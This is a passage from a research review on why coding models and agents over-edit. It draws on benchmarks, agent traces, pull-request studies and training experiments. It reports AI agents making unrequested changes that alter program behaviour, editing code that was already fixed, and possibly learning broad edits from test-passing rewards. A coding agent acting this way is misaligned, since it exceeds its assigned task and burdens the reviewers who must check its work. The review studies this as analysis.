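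GPT-5.1-Codex's precision, however, stayed low even when the prompt forbade a new solution. The results on mechanical bugs suggest that models over-edit by default and that an instruction can largely prevent it, but this isn't true of every model on harder bugs. When a model is unsure where the fault lies, a rewrite may be easier to produce than a small fix, regardless of the prompt.

Chai and colleagues examined 240 imperfect repairs by hand. In passing repairs that fixed every bug but also contained unnecessary edits, those edits were usually changes to nearby code that was already correct (66.8% of cases). Redundant checks made up only 9.8% and complete rewrites 7.8%. The contrast with the 64.2% for defensive generalization is smaller than it looks, because that figure covers only very large edits, which could have several labels, while the models in this test were told to keep their edits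 minimal.

Some repairs failed because of unnecessary edits. Of the failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every inserted bug but introduced a new one, and would have passed if the model had left the rest of the program alone. *PAFT* (2026), a study of how to train models to make smaller repairs, describes a similar patch that contained the right fix but failed the tests because it also moved and rewrote nearby statements. In the two-option calculation, surplus edits lowered the pass rate in these cases, so a reward for passing tests would discourage them. This evidence comes from finished models, though, and surplus edits may have a different effect on the pass rate of a weaker model in the middle of training.

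### Longer programs

Both main tests use fairly short programs, which can distort a measure of edit size. Ten extra tokens are a large fraction of a 30-token function but a negligible fraction of a long file. Ke and colleagues raise a related problem with their own measure, the share of a program's lines that a model modifies. Using it means assuming that reviewers find the same edit half as burdensome in a program twice as long.

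Chai and colleagues built a second, smaller set with longer programs and bugs that span several lines. It has 484 broken programs, 228 of which come from real software projects, in files of 110 to 1,222 lines. Opus 4.7 had an edit precision of 77.8%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 passed more often (84.3% against 75.8%). Opus 4.7 had written the bugs in the project files, which could have skewed the comparison. Still, the two models rank in the same order as in the test on short functions, which used different bugs, a different measure and a different prompt.

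GPT-5.1-Codex, an earlier model from the same company, scored 37.1% on this set, so GPT-5.5 is a clear improvement. Neither result is typical of everyday work, where the programmer often doesn't know which file contains the bug and the model has to look for it.

### Retries and test results don't make edits smaller

When a test fails, a programmer can use the error message to narrow down the fault. If models did the same, giving them test results should lead to more precise edits. Chai and colleagues tested this on 500 programs from the BigCodeBench part of their set, letting a model revise its answer up to three times. In one version, the model was given only its own failed attempts, and in the other it was also given the tests and error messages.

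Both versions raised the pass rate and the share of bugs fixed. Edit precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower for models that could see the tests and errors than for those that could not. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest edit precision of the systems with test feedback, but only about 50%.

This is roughly what one would expect from the procedure. The process ends when an attempt passes, so the model never goes back to remove unnecessary edits. If the first attempt fails, the model may also keep its unnecessary edits and add more. The stopping rule resembles a reward for passing tests, since neither depends on the size of the edit. But the retries did not train the models, so the result can't show how such a reward affects a model's editing habits. It does suggest that access to tests alone won't stop over-editing.

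### What these tests can say about causes

Both tests count against the version of the whole-file explanation in which the output format forces models to over-edit. Models normally wrote out the complete corrected code, including the parts that should stay the same, but they didn't all over-edit. Opus 4.7 wrote out whole functions with an average excess of 0.07, and a third of the passing repairs in the larger run were no bigger than the minimal fix. The explanation could still hold only as a claim about habits that models pick up from training data, which the tests didn't vary.

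BigCodeBench is public, so a model could reproduce a solution it had seen before. A separate check by Chai and colleagues suggests that such memorization plays a minor part at most.

Training choices are the most likely source of the differences between developers. Every model received the same functions and the same request, and neither model size nor reasoning accounts for the pattern. Developers choose their own training data, raters and rewards, and can change all three between releases. The fall in excess from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.6 could have happened because Anthropic added more examples of small edits, asked raters to penalise surplus changes, or put edit size into a reward.

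A model's response to an instruction to preserve code doesn't show which stage of training taught it to rewrite either, because it could have learned to follow such instructions whichever stage that was. Running the same test on one model before and after each stage would help. Companies don't release those intermediate versions of their commercial models, but some developers of open models publish both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the version tuned to follow instructions.

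### An early comparison of base and tuned models

Cassano, Li and colleagues made such a comparison in *Can It Edit?* (2023), more than two years before the other two tests. They wrote 105 Python editing tasks by hand. A third ask the model to fix an error, and the rest ask for new features or improvements. Each task comes with a detailed instruction and a short one. To measure surplus edits, they introduced ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never run.

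ExcessCode is based on the idea that a line no test runs is probably one nobody asked for. But tests can run a line even when they would pass without it. If a model rewrites a whole function and the tests run every line of the new version, ExcessCode is zero. It would probably miss many of the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added to fix an off-by-one error, because they include input checks, which run whenever the function does.

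The comparison covers three sizes of DeepSeekCoder, an open model. For each size, Cassano and colleagues tested the base model, the developer's own instruction-tuned version, and a version that they had tuned themselves on commits (changes that programmers saved to a project, each with a short description). With detailed instructions, ExcessCode and its standard error were:

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Tuned on commits |
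|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.32 ± 0.18 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.01 ± 0.42 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.17 |
| 33 billion | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.21 |

The base model had the most excess at every size, and the same was true with short instructions. Both kinds of tuning reduced the excess, which, taken at face value, counts against the idea that instruction tuning causes over-editing.

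There are good reasons to be cautious about the gap in ExcessCode between base and tuned models. Most of the differences are small compared with their standard errors. Some values exceed 1, so they can't be shares, and their unit is unclear. Base models also tend to keep writing after they have answered, and any extra functions they produce would count as excess because no test runs them, even though this is a different problem from rewriting code that already worked. Finally, ExcessCode was close to zero on error-fixing tasks for all five models whose results Cassano and colleagues broke down by type of task, so the gap may come mostly from requests for new features.

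Base models usually follow edit requests poorly, but with one worked example in the prompt, the largest DeepSeekCoder base model completed 47.7% of the tasks that had detailed instructions, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version (49.8%). Because these pass rates are close and both versions are openly available, researchers could repeat the comparison with a better measure by running both on the 400 broken functions and calculating their excess edit distance.

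## Traces of agents working in real repositories

A coding agent in a real repository has to find the fault before it can fix it. It may write a script to reproduce the bug, add print statements or try a fix that fails, and anything it doesn't remove afterwards ends up in the patch. Agents could therefore over-edit simply because they don't clean up. The log of a run records every edit and command in order, so researchers can use it to check whether this happened, which they can't do from the finished patch alone.

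### Tracing each edit to the step that wrote it

Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, analysed 7,660 runs in which an agent solved its task. The runs cover 18 models, all working through Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. SWE-bench Verified supplied 6,728 of the runs. The other 932 come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, which ask for new features. For each run, the researchers

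1. replayed the agent's edits in order on the original files, noting which step last wrote or deleted each line;
2. split the final patch into blocks and sorted them into code, tests, documentation and so on;
3. matched each block to the latest step that had touched it;
4. labelled that step as debugging (exploring, reproducing the bug or trying out a hypothesis), fixing, revising a fix or cleaning up;
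5. graded each block as needed or unneeded, by undoing it and rerunning the task's tests.

On SWE-bench Verified, the replay reproduced the submitted patch exactly in 96.7% of runs, and the researchers dropped the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled most of the steps, and no person checked the labels. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 10,000 steps, its labels matched the earlier ones 89% of the time on whether a step was debugging.

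### More lines, but mostly tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who had solved the same tasks. The ratio depends heavily on which of the agent's lines count:

| Lines counted | Agent's lines ÷ developer's lines, median model |
|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The first figure exaggerates the difference because it includes the agent's tests but not the developer's, which SWE-bench stores separately from the fix. The extra edits are test edits plus any other block that the task's tests don't need. Of these extra edits, 61% are tests, 21% are code and 13% are documentation.

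Many of the added tests are useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ratio in an earlier comparison of 28 systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The median system's successful patches changed about 2.2 times as many lines as developers' patches and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code. Tests may therefore not explain all of the difference for those older systems.

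Most of the code in the Copilot CLI patches was needed. Average necessity precision for code was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three left significantly more. Both averages are high partly because a patch with a single code block normally scores 1, since undoing that block brings the bug back. Half of the developers' patches have only one code block. Among patches with more than one, agents scored about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

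On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits, while tests made up only 26%. Agents' code was again about as necessary as developers' code (0.797 vs. 0.785).

### A stricter check reverses the comparison

Patches that pass a task's tests are often not good enough to merge. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tests also leave a lot of behaviour unchecked, so a block of code that isn't needed to pass them may still do something.

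To test whether agents' seemingly unneeded code blocks affected program behavior, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block in question, and the developer's version. Of the 3,559 blocks they checked, 89% changed how the program behaved. Some, for example, raised or suppressed an exception on inputs close to the one in the bug report.

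In 35% of the 3,559 cases, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the researchers reclassified these blocks as needed. In 45%, it behaved like the patch without the block, which means the agent had changed something the developer left alone. The reclassification raised developers' average from 0.864 to 0.970 and agents' from 0.887 to 0.925. This moved agents from ahead of developers to behind them, and no model was significantly better than developers any more.

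This check favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard, so any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches. An agent's block matches only if the agent made the same choice. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, agents are 0.8 points ahead. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that agents write more useless code than developers, but better evidence that they more often change behaviour the developer chose not to touch, a form of over-editing that matters to a reviewer.

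Memorised solutions could make agents look better than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or solutions in training. An agent that remembers the developer's fix will tend to write a patch of similar size. Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, since agents also matched developers on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original.

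### Why single functions give a worse impression

In the tests on short functions, by contrast, some models added dozens of unneeded lines. The difference is partly due to the measures used. Necessity precision is scored by undoing each continuous block of edits and counting the whole block as needed if a test then fails. A model that rewrites an entire function in one block to make a one-token fix could therefore get a perfect score, even if the block contains 60 new lines. Excess edit distance would count nearly all of those lines as surplus.

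The ratio of 0.86 for code lines is some evidence that agents aren't making large rewrites inside blocks that needed to change. But it compares agents' edits with developers' fixes, which may not be minimal, while Zhu and colleagues compared models' edits with a fix of one or two lines.

The working conditions differ too. Copilot CLI lets a model replace a chosen piece of text instead of writing out the whole file. The agent can also read the surrounding code and run the project's tests, which may make it less likely to rewrite code that already works. None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so it is unknown how much each one contributes.

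### Pull requests on GitHub

Public pull requests (changes submitted to a project for review) don't clearly show whether agents make larger changes than people. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. The median was 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people, and the difference was not significant. Agents changed slightly fewer files, a median of three versus four for people, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a similarly small gap.

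Other studies disagree about whether agents or people make larger changes. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), human pull requests were larger than agents' and touched more files. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked at individual commits and found that AI-assisted ones tended to add more lines, in more files, than commits people wrote alone.

The comparisons by Pham and Ghaleb can't show whether agents over-edit, because the agents and people were doing different work. New features made up 43% of the agents' pull requests and 28% of the people's. An agent given smaller jobs could over-edit all of them and still submit pull requests of ordinary size.

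### Debugging leftovers supply little of the unneeded code

Agents' failure to clean up after debugging explains very little of the unneeded code. Goel and colleagues traced 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks, or 3.9%, to debugging steps. Another 83% came from steps in which the agent wrote its fix, and 11% from steps in which it revised one. The debugging share on DeepSWE was almost the same, at 3.7%. Agents kept much of what they wrote while debugging, but nearly all of it was tests.

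Agents also write the unneeded code early. In 3,031 runs, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. The researchers graded the patches from that point in these runs and found that they already contained nearly all of the final code. Their necessity precision was 0.710, compared with 0.700 at the end.

In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) instead attribute unnecessary edits to the agent's search for a fix. They argue that agents make speculative edits and leave them in place after abandoning the idea behind them. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing, but only three of those lines were necessary. The researchers removed edits from successful kernel repairs for as long as the patched kernel still survived a script that had crashed the unpatched one. Across four agents, they could delete between 17.9% and 32.9%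 of the changed lines.

The *TRIM* results suggest that many removable lines did not come from abandoned ideas. The procedure first deletes whole rounds of edits, then looks for single edits to delete. It shortened patches from SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, by 17.9% in total, of which deleting whole rounds contributed 5.6 percentage points. Most of the surplus was therefore in the same round as an edit the patch needed, as one would expect if the model wrote it as part of its fix. The crash script is also a much weaker check than a project's full tests, so some of the deleted lines may have served a purpose.

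The two studies also classify changes differently. If an agent presents a change as its solution, the tests fail, and it adds a second change, Goel and colleagues may label both as fixing, while Mathai and colleagues would count the first as left over from the search for a fix. The 3.9% figure is therefore good evidence that agents rarely leave behind print statements and experiments, but weaker evidence that they rarely leave failed fixes in place.

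Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered how they would interpret the debugging share. They would conclude that leftovers were a major source of unneeded code if the share was at least 40%, and that the unneeded code was in the fix if it was under 15%. In the second case, they would "redirect to training-time causes". The share was 25.7% over all blocks, including tests, and fell below 15% only for code alone. The researchers made code their main measure after a pilot showed that most extra edits were tests. That switch is sensible because the grading can't assess added tests, but the conclusion that the unneeded code was in the fix depends on it.

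A low share suggests that training is the cause only by ruling out other explanations, and it does not rule out the agent's instructions, which could also lead a model to write broader fixes. A low share also does not favour any one of the three proposed causes, because habits learned from whole files, from raters or from test-passing rewards would all appear in the steps where the model writes its fix.

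The models mostly treated this code as part of the solution. When the researchers asked each model, or a closely related one, to justify every block of the patch and drop the ones it couldn't, it dropped only 36% of the unneeded code.

### The harness matters more for clutter than for code

Over-editing seems to depend more on the model than on the harness, the software that turns a model into a coding agent. Goel and colleagues compared patches by the same models on the same tasks in Copilot CLI and in four other harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Average necessity precision for code differed by less than one percentage point in every comparison, while the gap between the best and worst models in Copilot CLI was 18 points.

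Raw patch size is another matter. Five of the systems that Luo and colleagues examined ran on the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and their successful patches differed enormously in length:

| System | Average size relative to developers' patches | Tasks solved | Solved with extra test or reproduction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi | +82% | 373 | 0 |
| Moatless | +133% | 354 | 4 |
| Augment | +192% | 352 | 38 |
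| Refact | +654% | 372 | 200 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | 333 | 43 |

A few extreme cases can skew these averages. Luo and colleagues divide the size of each patch by the size of the developer's patch and average the ratios. If the developer's patch is two lines, a system that submits a two-line fix along with a leftover 100-line script gets a ratio above 50. Much of the variation probably reflects whether the system deletes such files before submitting its patch.

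Some of the extra code may come from how much freedom the model has. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps, produced patches 18% larger than developers'. SWE-agent's patches with the same model were about 11 times the size of developers', though 136 of the 168 contained extra test or reproduction files. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) also found that Agentless often wrote the shorter patch when both systems solved a task. The harnesses that Goel and colleagues compared all let the model choose its own steps, so their result doesn't rule out that a fixed sequence affects patch size.

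### Differences between models, and the link with success

The three models that did significantly worse than developers under the task tests are successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 had a necessity precision of 0.79, 0.79 and 0.77. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved about the same share of tasks (81.4% and 80.6%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. The gap remains after controlling for which tasks each model solved. The most likely cause is something in how Google trains the series, but we can't tell from these runs whether it is the data, the raters or the reward.

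The ranking of developers differs from the one for short functions, where OpenAI's models made the largest edits. Here, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest necessity precision of all 18 models, at 0.946. OpenAI's models may have improved, since the ones tested here are newer, or they may over-edit in a way this test misses, since the measure can't detect surplus lines inside a needed block.

Across the 18 models, solving more SWE-bench Verified tasks was almost uncorrelated with writing necessary code (rank correlation −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfectly reversed order). On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

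A reward for passing tests could produce the DeepSWE result. In the two-option calculation, this reward pushes a model towards broad edits when they pass more often than small ones. They plausibly do on long tasks with many requirements, where code for an extra case may happen to satisfy a hidden test. The models pushed furthest towards broad edits would then pass more often and also leave more surplus code.

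But the correlation doesn't show that this happened. It compares 17 finished models from a few companies, which differ in their data, raters and size as well as their rewards. The DeepSWE tests are also fairly limited, since even developers' patches score only 0.785. Stronger models may write more useful code that the tests don't check, which would produce the same correlation. Harder tasks explain little of the correlation, which is still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model solved.

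Most importantly, Goel and colleagues graded only successful patches, so we can't compare the pass rates of broad and small edits without also having the failures. One could make this comparison by having a single model attempt each task many times and checking whether its larger or smaller patches pass more often.

Luo and colleagues found a similar association between success and patch size. Patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems were on average 223% larger than developers' patches, compared with 118% for the 12 lowest-ranked. The tendency is mild for individual patches, as a random patch from the higher-ranked group is larger than a random patch from the lower-ranked group about 58% of the time.

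### Instructions to keep the patch small

Adding one sentence to the prompt cut excess editing by about a third in the test on short functions. Such instructions appear to do much less in real repositories. Luo and colleagues grouped their systems by what the prompts said about patch size. Systems explicitly told to keep the patch small wrote patches 209% larger than developers' patches, compared with 191% larger for systems with no such instruction and 50% larger for systems whose prompts only hinted at keeping it small.

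This comparison is between different systems, and Luo and colleagues present it only as an association. A system's builders may have added the instruction because its patches were too long. The count of changed lines also includes tests and scripts, and a model might not apply an instruction about the fix to those. Measuring the instruction's effect requires an experiment that changes only the instruction.

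Goel and colleagues planned to test whether an instruction to preserve existing code would reduce unneeded edits. They predicted that it would cut those from fix steps by at least 20% and those from debugging steps by less than 10%. They never ran the experiment, because they found that debugging left so little code behind.

Asking a model to shorten a finished patch reduces its size but can break the fix. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 SWE-agent's patches and asked for more concise versions. Average size fell from 691% above developers' patches to 42% above, but the number of solved tasks fell from 333 to 303. On short functions, by contrast, the preservation instruction had slightly raised the pass rate. Surplus lines are harder to identify in a large project, and a model that starts from a long patch may cut something the fix relies on.

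Prompts have a large effect on whether an agent edits working code at all. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developer's fix, so the right response was to leave the code alone. With only the bug report as a prompt, agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models:

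| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 detected that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs under each of the last two instructions. It edited less under the last one, apparently because that prompt presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. But when the code contained a failed fix by a weaker model, the same instruction increased how often Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone, from 71% to 81% of cases.

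Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this tendency to edit comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. If every training task contains a bug, an agent that changes nothing always fails, so rewarding it for passing tests will teach it never to leave the code unchanged. But the example repairs used in instruction tuning also nearly always contain a change, so they could produce the same tendency. Gloaguen and colleagues trained no models, so they could not separate the two causes. A direct test of their explanation would be to train two copies of a model with reinforcement learning and include already solved tasks for only one of them.

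## Changes to training data and output format

If training on whole files causes over-editing, a model trained on more edits should make smaller ones. If the cause is having to write out the whole file, a model that writes only the changed lines should also change less. Researchers have tried both, but mostly to get more correct code or cheaper output, and few measured how much code the models changed.

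### What the training data contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the data mixtures behind their leading models, so outsiders don't know how much of the data is whole files, commits or diffs. Open models and datasets provide partial evidence.

Developers usually start by pretraining models on whole files. Piterbarg and colleagues, for example, pretrained two small models on 72 billion tokens of web text and Python files, a mixture inspired by that of Code Llama, Meta's open coding model. The pretraining data for some open models also includes code changes. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that StarCoder's data included commits and StarCoder2's included GitHub issues and pull requests. It also reports that open models, especially small ones, still struggle to follow edit instructions, even though many have trained on commits.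 This finding concerns whether the edits are correct, not how large they are.

The instruction datasets fit the whole-file explanation better. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that each item in coding datasets written by language models is typically a single function or a solution to a contest problem. A model tuned on such data learns to answer with complete code.

Raw records of changes are not scarce. CommitPack, a public collection of commits that each touch one file, holds 4 terabytes. But its creators judged only 2 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000, good enough for fine-tuning, and released that part as CommitPackFT. Zi and colleagues compare it with two other sets of changes, one of which is the set of commits used for tuning in *Can It Edit?*:

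| Dataset | Number of changes | Median lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| CommitPackFT | 702,062 | 4 |
| *Can It Edit?* training set | 43,971 | 7 |
| AgentPack | 1,875,014 | 81 |

Training on commits, even small ones, doesn't necessarily teach a model to limit its edits. People often put several unrelated edits into one commit and describe them in a few words. A model trained on such commits and their messages could learn to make more changes than a short request mentions, and this cause of over-editing would be unrelated to whole files.

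Training on commits can still train a model to generate whole files. Aggarwal and colleagues give the model the file as it was before the commit, with the commit message as the instruction, and train it to write the file as it was afterwards. The change is small, but the model has to write out the whole file.

### Training on edits

The table compares four studies that trained models on edits or edit-like data. Of these, only *PAFT* was built around edit size:

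| Study | Models | Training data | Main comparison | Edit size measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piterbarg and colleagues | Six, from 150 million to 14 billion parameters | Programs split into sequences of insertions | Same models trained on the same programs whole | No |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | DeepSeekCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | Edits written by models, plus commits | Same models before tuning, and with other tuning methods | Only indirectly, on some tasks |
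| Zi and colleagues | Four, from 1.3 to 7 billion | Changes by agents and people | Same models untuned, or tuned on human commits | No |
| *PAFT* | Three, from 6.7 to 8 billion | Pairs of buggy and fixed programs | Same models untuned, or tuned in the ordinary way | Yes |

Piterbarg and colleagues make artificial edits from finished programs. Their method, LintSeq, deletes a random line, then uses a linter, a tool that finds errors in code without running it, to find and delete any lines that no longer work, such as one that uses a variable the deleted line defined. It repeats this until the program is empty. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that builds the program.

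The comparison is clean because both training sets contain the same programs and differ only in form. After training on insertions, the smallest model solved 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 9.1% after training on whole programs. But every test asked for a new program, so there was no existing code to over-edit. The training edits also only add lines, so they include no examples of replacing a faulty line, which most bug fixes require.

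Aggarwal and colleagues built the NextCoder models. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B write flawed code, then an improved version, then instructions for getting from one to the other. They combined about 127,000 of these examples with a similar number of commits from CommitPackFT. The commits are half of the examples but 11% of the tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model fixed 81.1% of the bugs in HumanEvalFix, a version of HumanEval with bugs put in by hand, up from 73.8% before training.

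Nearly all the NextCoder results measure correctness. The exception is DiffBLEU, a score used for some tasks in one benchmark, which compares the model's edit with a reference edit. It would penalise some unnecessary changes, but it doesn't distinguish them from incorrect ones.

These data may encourage large edits. The flawed programs have weaknesses in several areas at once, and each example comes with instructions in four styles, including very brief ones such as "Hey modify the given code to improve its runtime". If the improved version also fixes the other weaknesses, the model learns to answer a narrow request with broad changes.

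AgentPack comes closest to testing the effect of edit size, though that was not its purpose. Zi and colleagues collected changes that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's agent made with people in public projects between April and October 2025. They fine-tuned base models on the Python changes and compared them with models tuned on the human commits from *Can It Edit?*, whose median size is less than a tenth as large. On HumanEvalFix, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder passed 50% of the time after training on AgentPack, 45% after training on the human commits and 39% without fine-tuning.

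Each of these models wrote 20 answers to every problem, and the bugs are small and known. Comparing the sizes of the working repairs would show whether training on larger changes leads to larger repairs, but Zi and colleagues report only pass rates. The two datasets also differ in other ways. AgentPack has longer descriptions and many new features, and the researchers left out the longest changes when training.

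Training on agents' changes could also teach a model to over-edit. Goel and colleagues recommend filtering agents' runs before training on them, by removing the blocks that aren't needed to pass the tests, but they haven't tried this.

### Training on small repairs

*PAFT* provides the best evidence that training data affect edit size. Its training set has only 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs, for exercises ranging from introductory to contest level. The median repair has a total of 11 added and removed lines. The researchers trained three open models on these pairs and tested them on Java bugs from real projects (Defects4J) and in single functions (HumanEval-Java).

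They measured edits by the average number of characters that a model inserted, deleted or replaced, ignoring comments and differences in spacing. Unlike excess edit distance, this includes the characters that the fix needed:

| Test and model | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, Qwen3-8B | 190.7 | 101.8 | 68.6 |
| Defects4J, OpenCoder-8B | 137.9 | 110.2 | 78.8 |
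| Defects4J, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 142.9 | 93.5 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval-Java, Qwen3-8B | 257.7 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| HumanEval-Java, OpenCoder-8B | 233.3 | 100.4 | 74.2 |
| HumanEval-Java, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 285.2 | 112.8 | 103.3 |

The middle column is the most relevant to what causes large edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs, with nothing added to discourage large edits, made edits 20% to 71% smaller. The example answers were complete programs, and the tuned models still wrote out complete code. So a model can learn to make smaller edits from examples whose answers keep most of the original, without changing its output format.

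These averages cover only repairs that passed the tests, so a model could score better by solving different bugs. That might explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not the 70% reduction in the size of Qwen3-8B's edits on HumanEval-Java, since its pass rate rose only from 44.8% to 51.3%.

Fine-tuning for repair doesn't always make edits smaller. When DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was fine-tuned with RepairLLaMA, an earlier method, its edits on Defects4J averaged 149.1 characters, slightly more than the untuned model's. Asking the untuned model to make "the minimal change" didn't help either, leaving the average at 148.6, although a similar request had worked well on the leading models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on minimal fixes, and its edits became almost minimal on the kinds of bug in its training data.

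#### What the extra weighting adds

The full PAFT method changes how much each token counts in training. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model for giving a low probability to the correct next token, and counts every token in the answer equally. PAFT finds stretches of the corrected program that match the buggy one and counts their tokens double.

Suppose the corrected program has 100 tokens, of which 98 are unchanged. If w is the weight on an unchanged token, then

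share of the training signal on changed tokens = 2 ÷ (2 + 98w)

The fix accounts for 2% of the training signal with equal weights, 1% with w = 2 and 0.5% with w = 4. Copying therefore makes up most of the signal even in ordinary fine-tuning, which may be why such training already shrinks edits so much. A heavier weight on copying leaves less of the signal for learning the fix.

PAFT makes two other changes. The model also learns to predict the prompt, including the buggy code, and it sees the smallest repairs first in each pass through the data. The researchers separated some of these ingredients with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J:

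| Training | Pass rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| Prompt included, smallest repairs first | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| The same, with copied tokens counting double | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| The same, with copied tokens counting four times | 8.2% | 106.9 |

The double weight reduced edits by 27% compared with the row above it, but by only 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A version that counted copied tokens double but did not train on the prompt averaged 112.2, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With pass rates this low, the averages are based on few bugs, and some of the differences may be noise. The evidence that training on small repairs leads to small edits is much stronger than the evidence for the weighting.

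#### A remedy isn't a cause

PAFT's result suggests that the habit of over-editing is easy to change, since 1,535 examples were enough. It does not show that the models over-edited because they lacked examples of small repairs. They had already been through other training, and brief training on small repairs could hide a habit that came from raters or from a reward for passing tests.

A better test of the whole-file explanation would tune three copies of a base model. The first would train on buggy programs with small fixes, the second on the same programs with working but broad rewrites, and the third on only the corrected programs, with a task description in place of the buggy code. If whole-file data are enough to cause over-editing, the third copy should rewrite far more than the first. Comparing the first two copies would show how much the size of the example edits matters.

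The closest existing comparison, between base models and models tuned on commits in *Can It Edit?*, is too imprecise to settle the question.

### Three ways to write an edit

The output format decides how much a model has to write and what the surrounding software keeps unchanged. Suppose one line is wrong in a 300-line file:

| Format | What the model writes | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
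| Full rewrite | All 300 lines | Nothing |
| Search-and-replace | The old line, with enough of its neighbours to identify it, then the new text | Everything outside the quoted passage |
| Unified diff | Line numbers, the old line marked for removal, the new line marked for addition, and usually three unchanged lines on either side | Everything outside that region |

The partial formats remove the copying risk for the rest of the file, because the model never writes those lines. But unlike a full rewrite, a search-and-replace edit fails if the quoted passage doesn't match the file or matches it in two places, and a unified diff can go wrong if its line numbers are off. *SWE-Tester* (2026), a study that trains models to write tests reproducing reported bugs, uses search-and-replace to avoid the line-number problem.

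Cursor's argument in 2024 was that models write full files better than diffs because they have seen more of them. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the same editing examples, changing only the format of the answers. The pass rates are averages over four benchmarks:

| Format of the training answers | Average pass rate |
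|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 57.1% |
| Unified diff with no unchanged lines | 14.1% |
| Standard unified diff | 33.2% |
| Standard unified diff, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff that locates the edit by its text | 54.4% |
| Replacement of whole functions | 57.3% |

Cursor was right about diffs with line numbers, which did badly even after training. But formats that locate an edit by the text at that place did nearly as well as full rewrites, and replacing whole functions did just as well as full rewrites. Cheng and colleagues think scattered fragments are unnatural output for models trained on well-formed code. This supports the idea that training on whole files affects which formats a model handles well, but it isn't evidence about edit size.

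Zi and colleagues also found that the output format affects correctness. They compared a search-and-replace format with one in which the model writes the changed regions and puts an ellipsis wherever it skips unchanged code. After training on the same sample of AgentPack, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder passed 52% of HumanEvalFix with ellipses and 36% with search-and-replace.

### Whether the format changes how much a model edits

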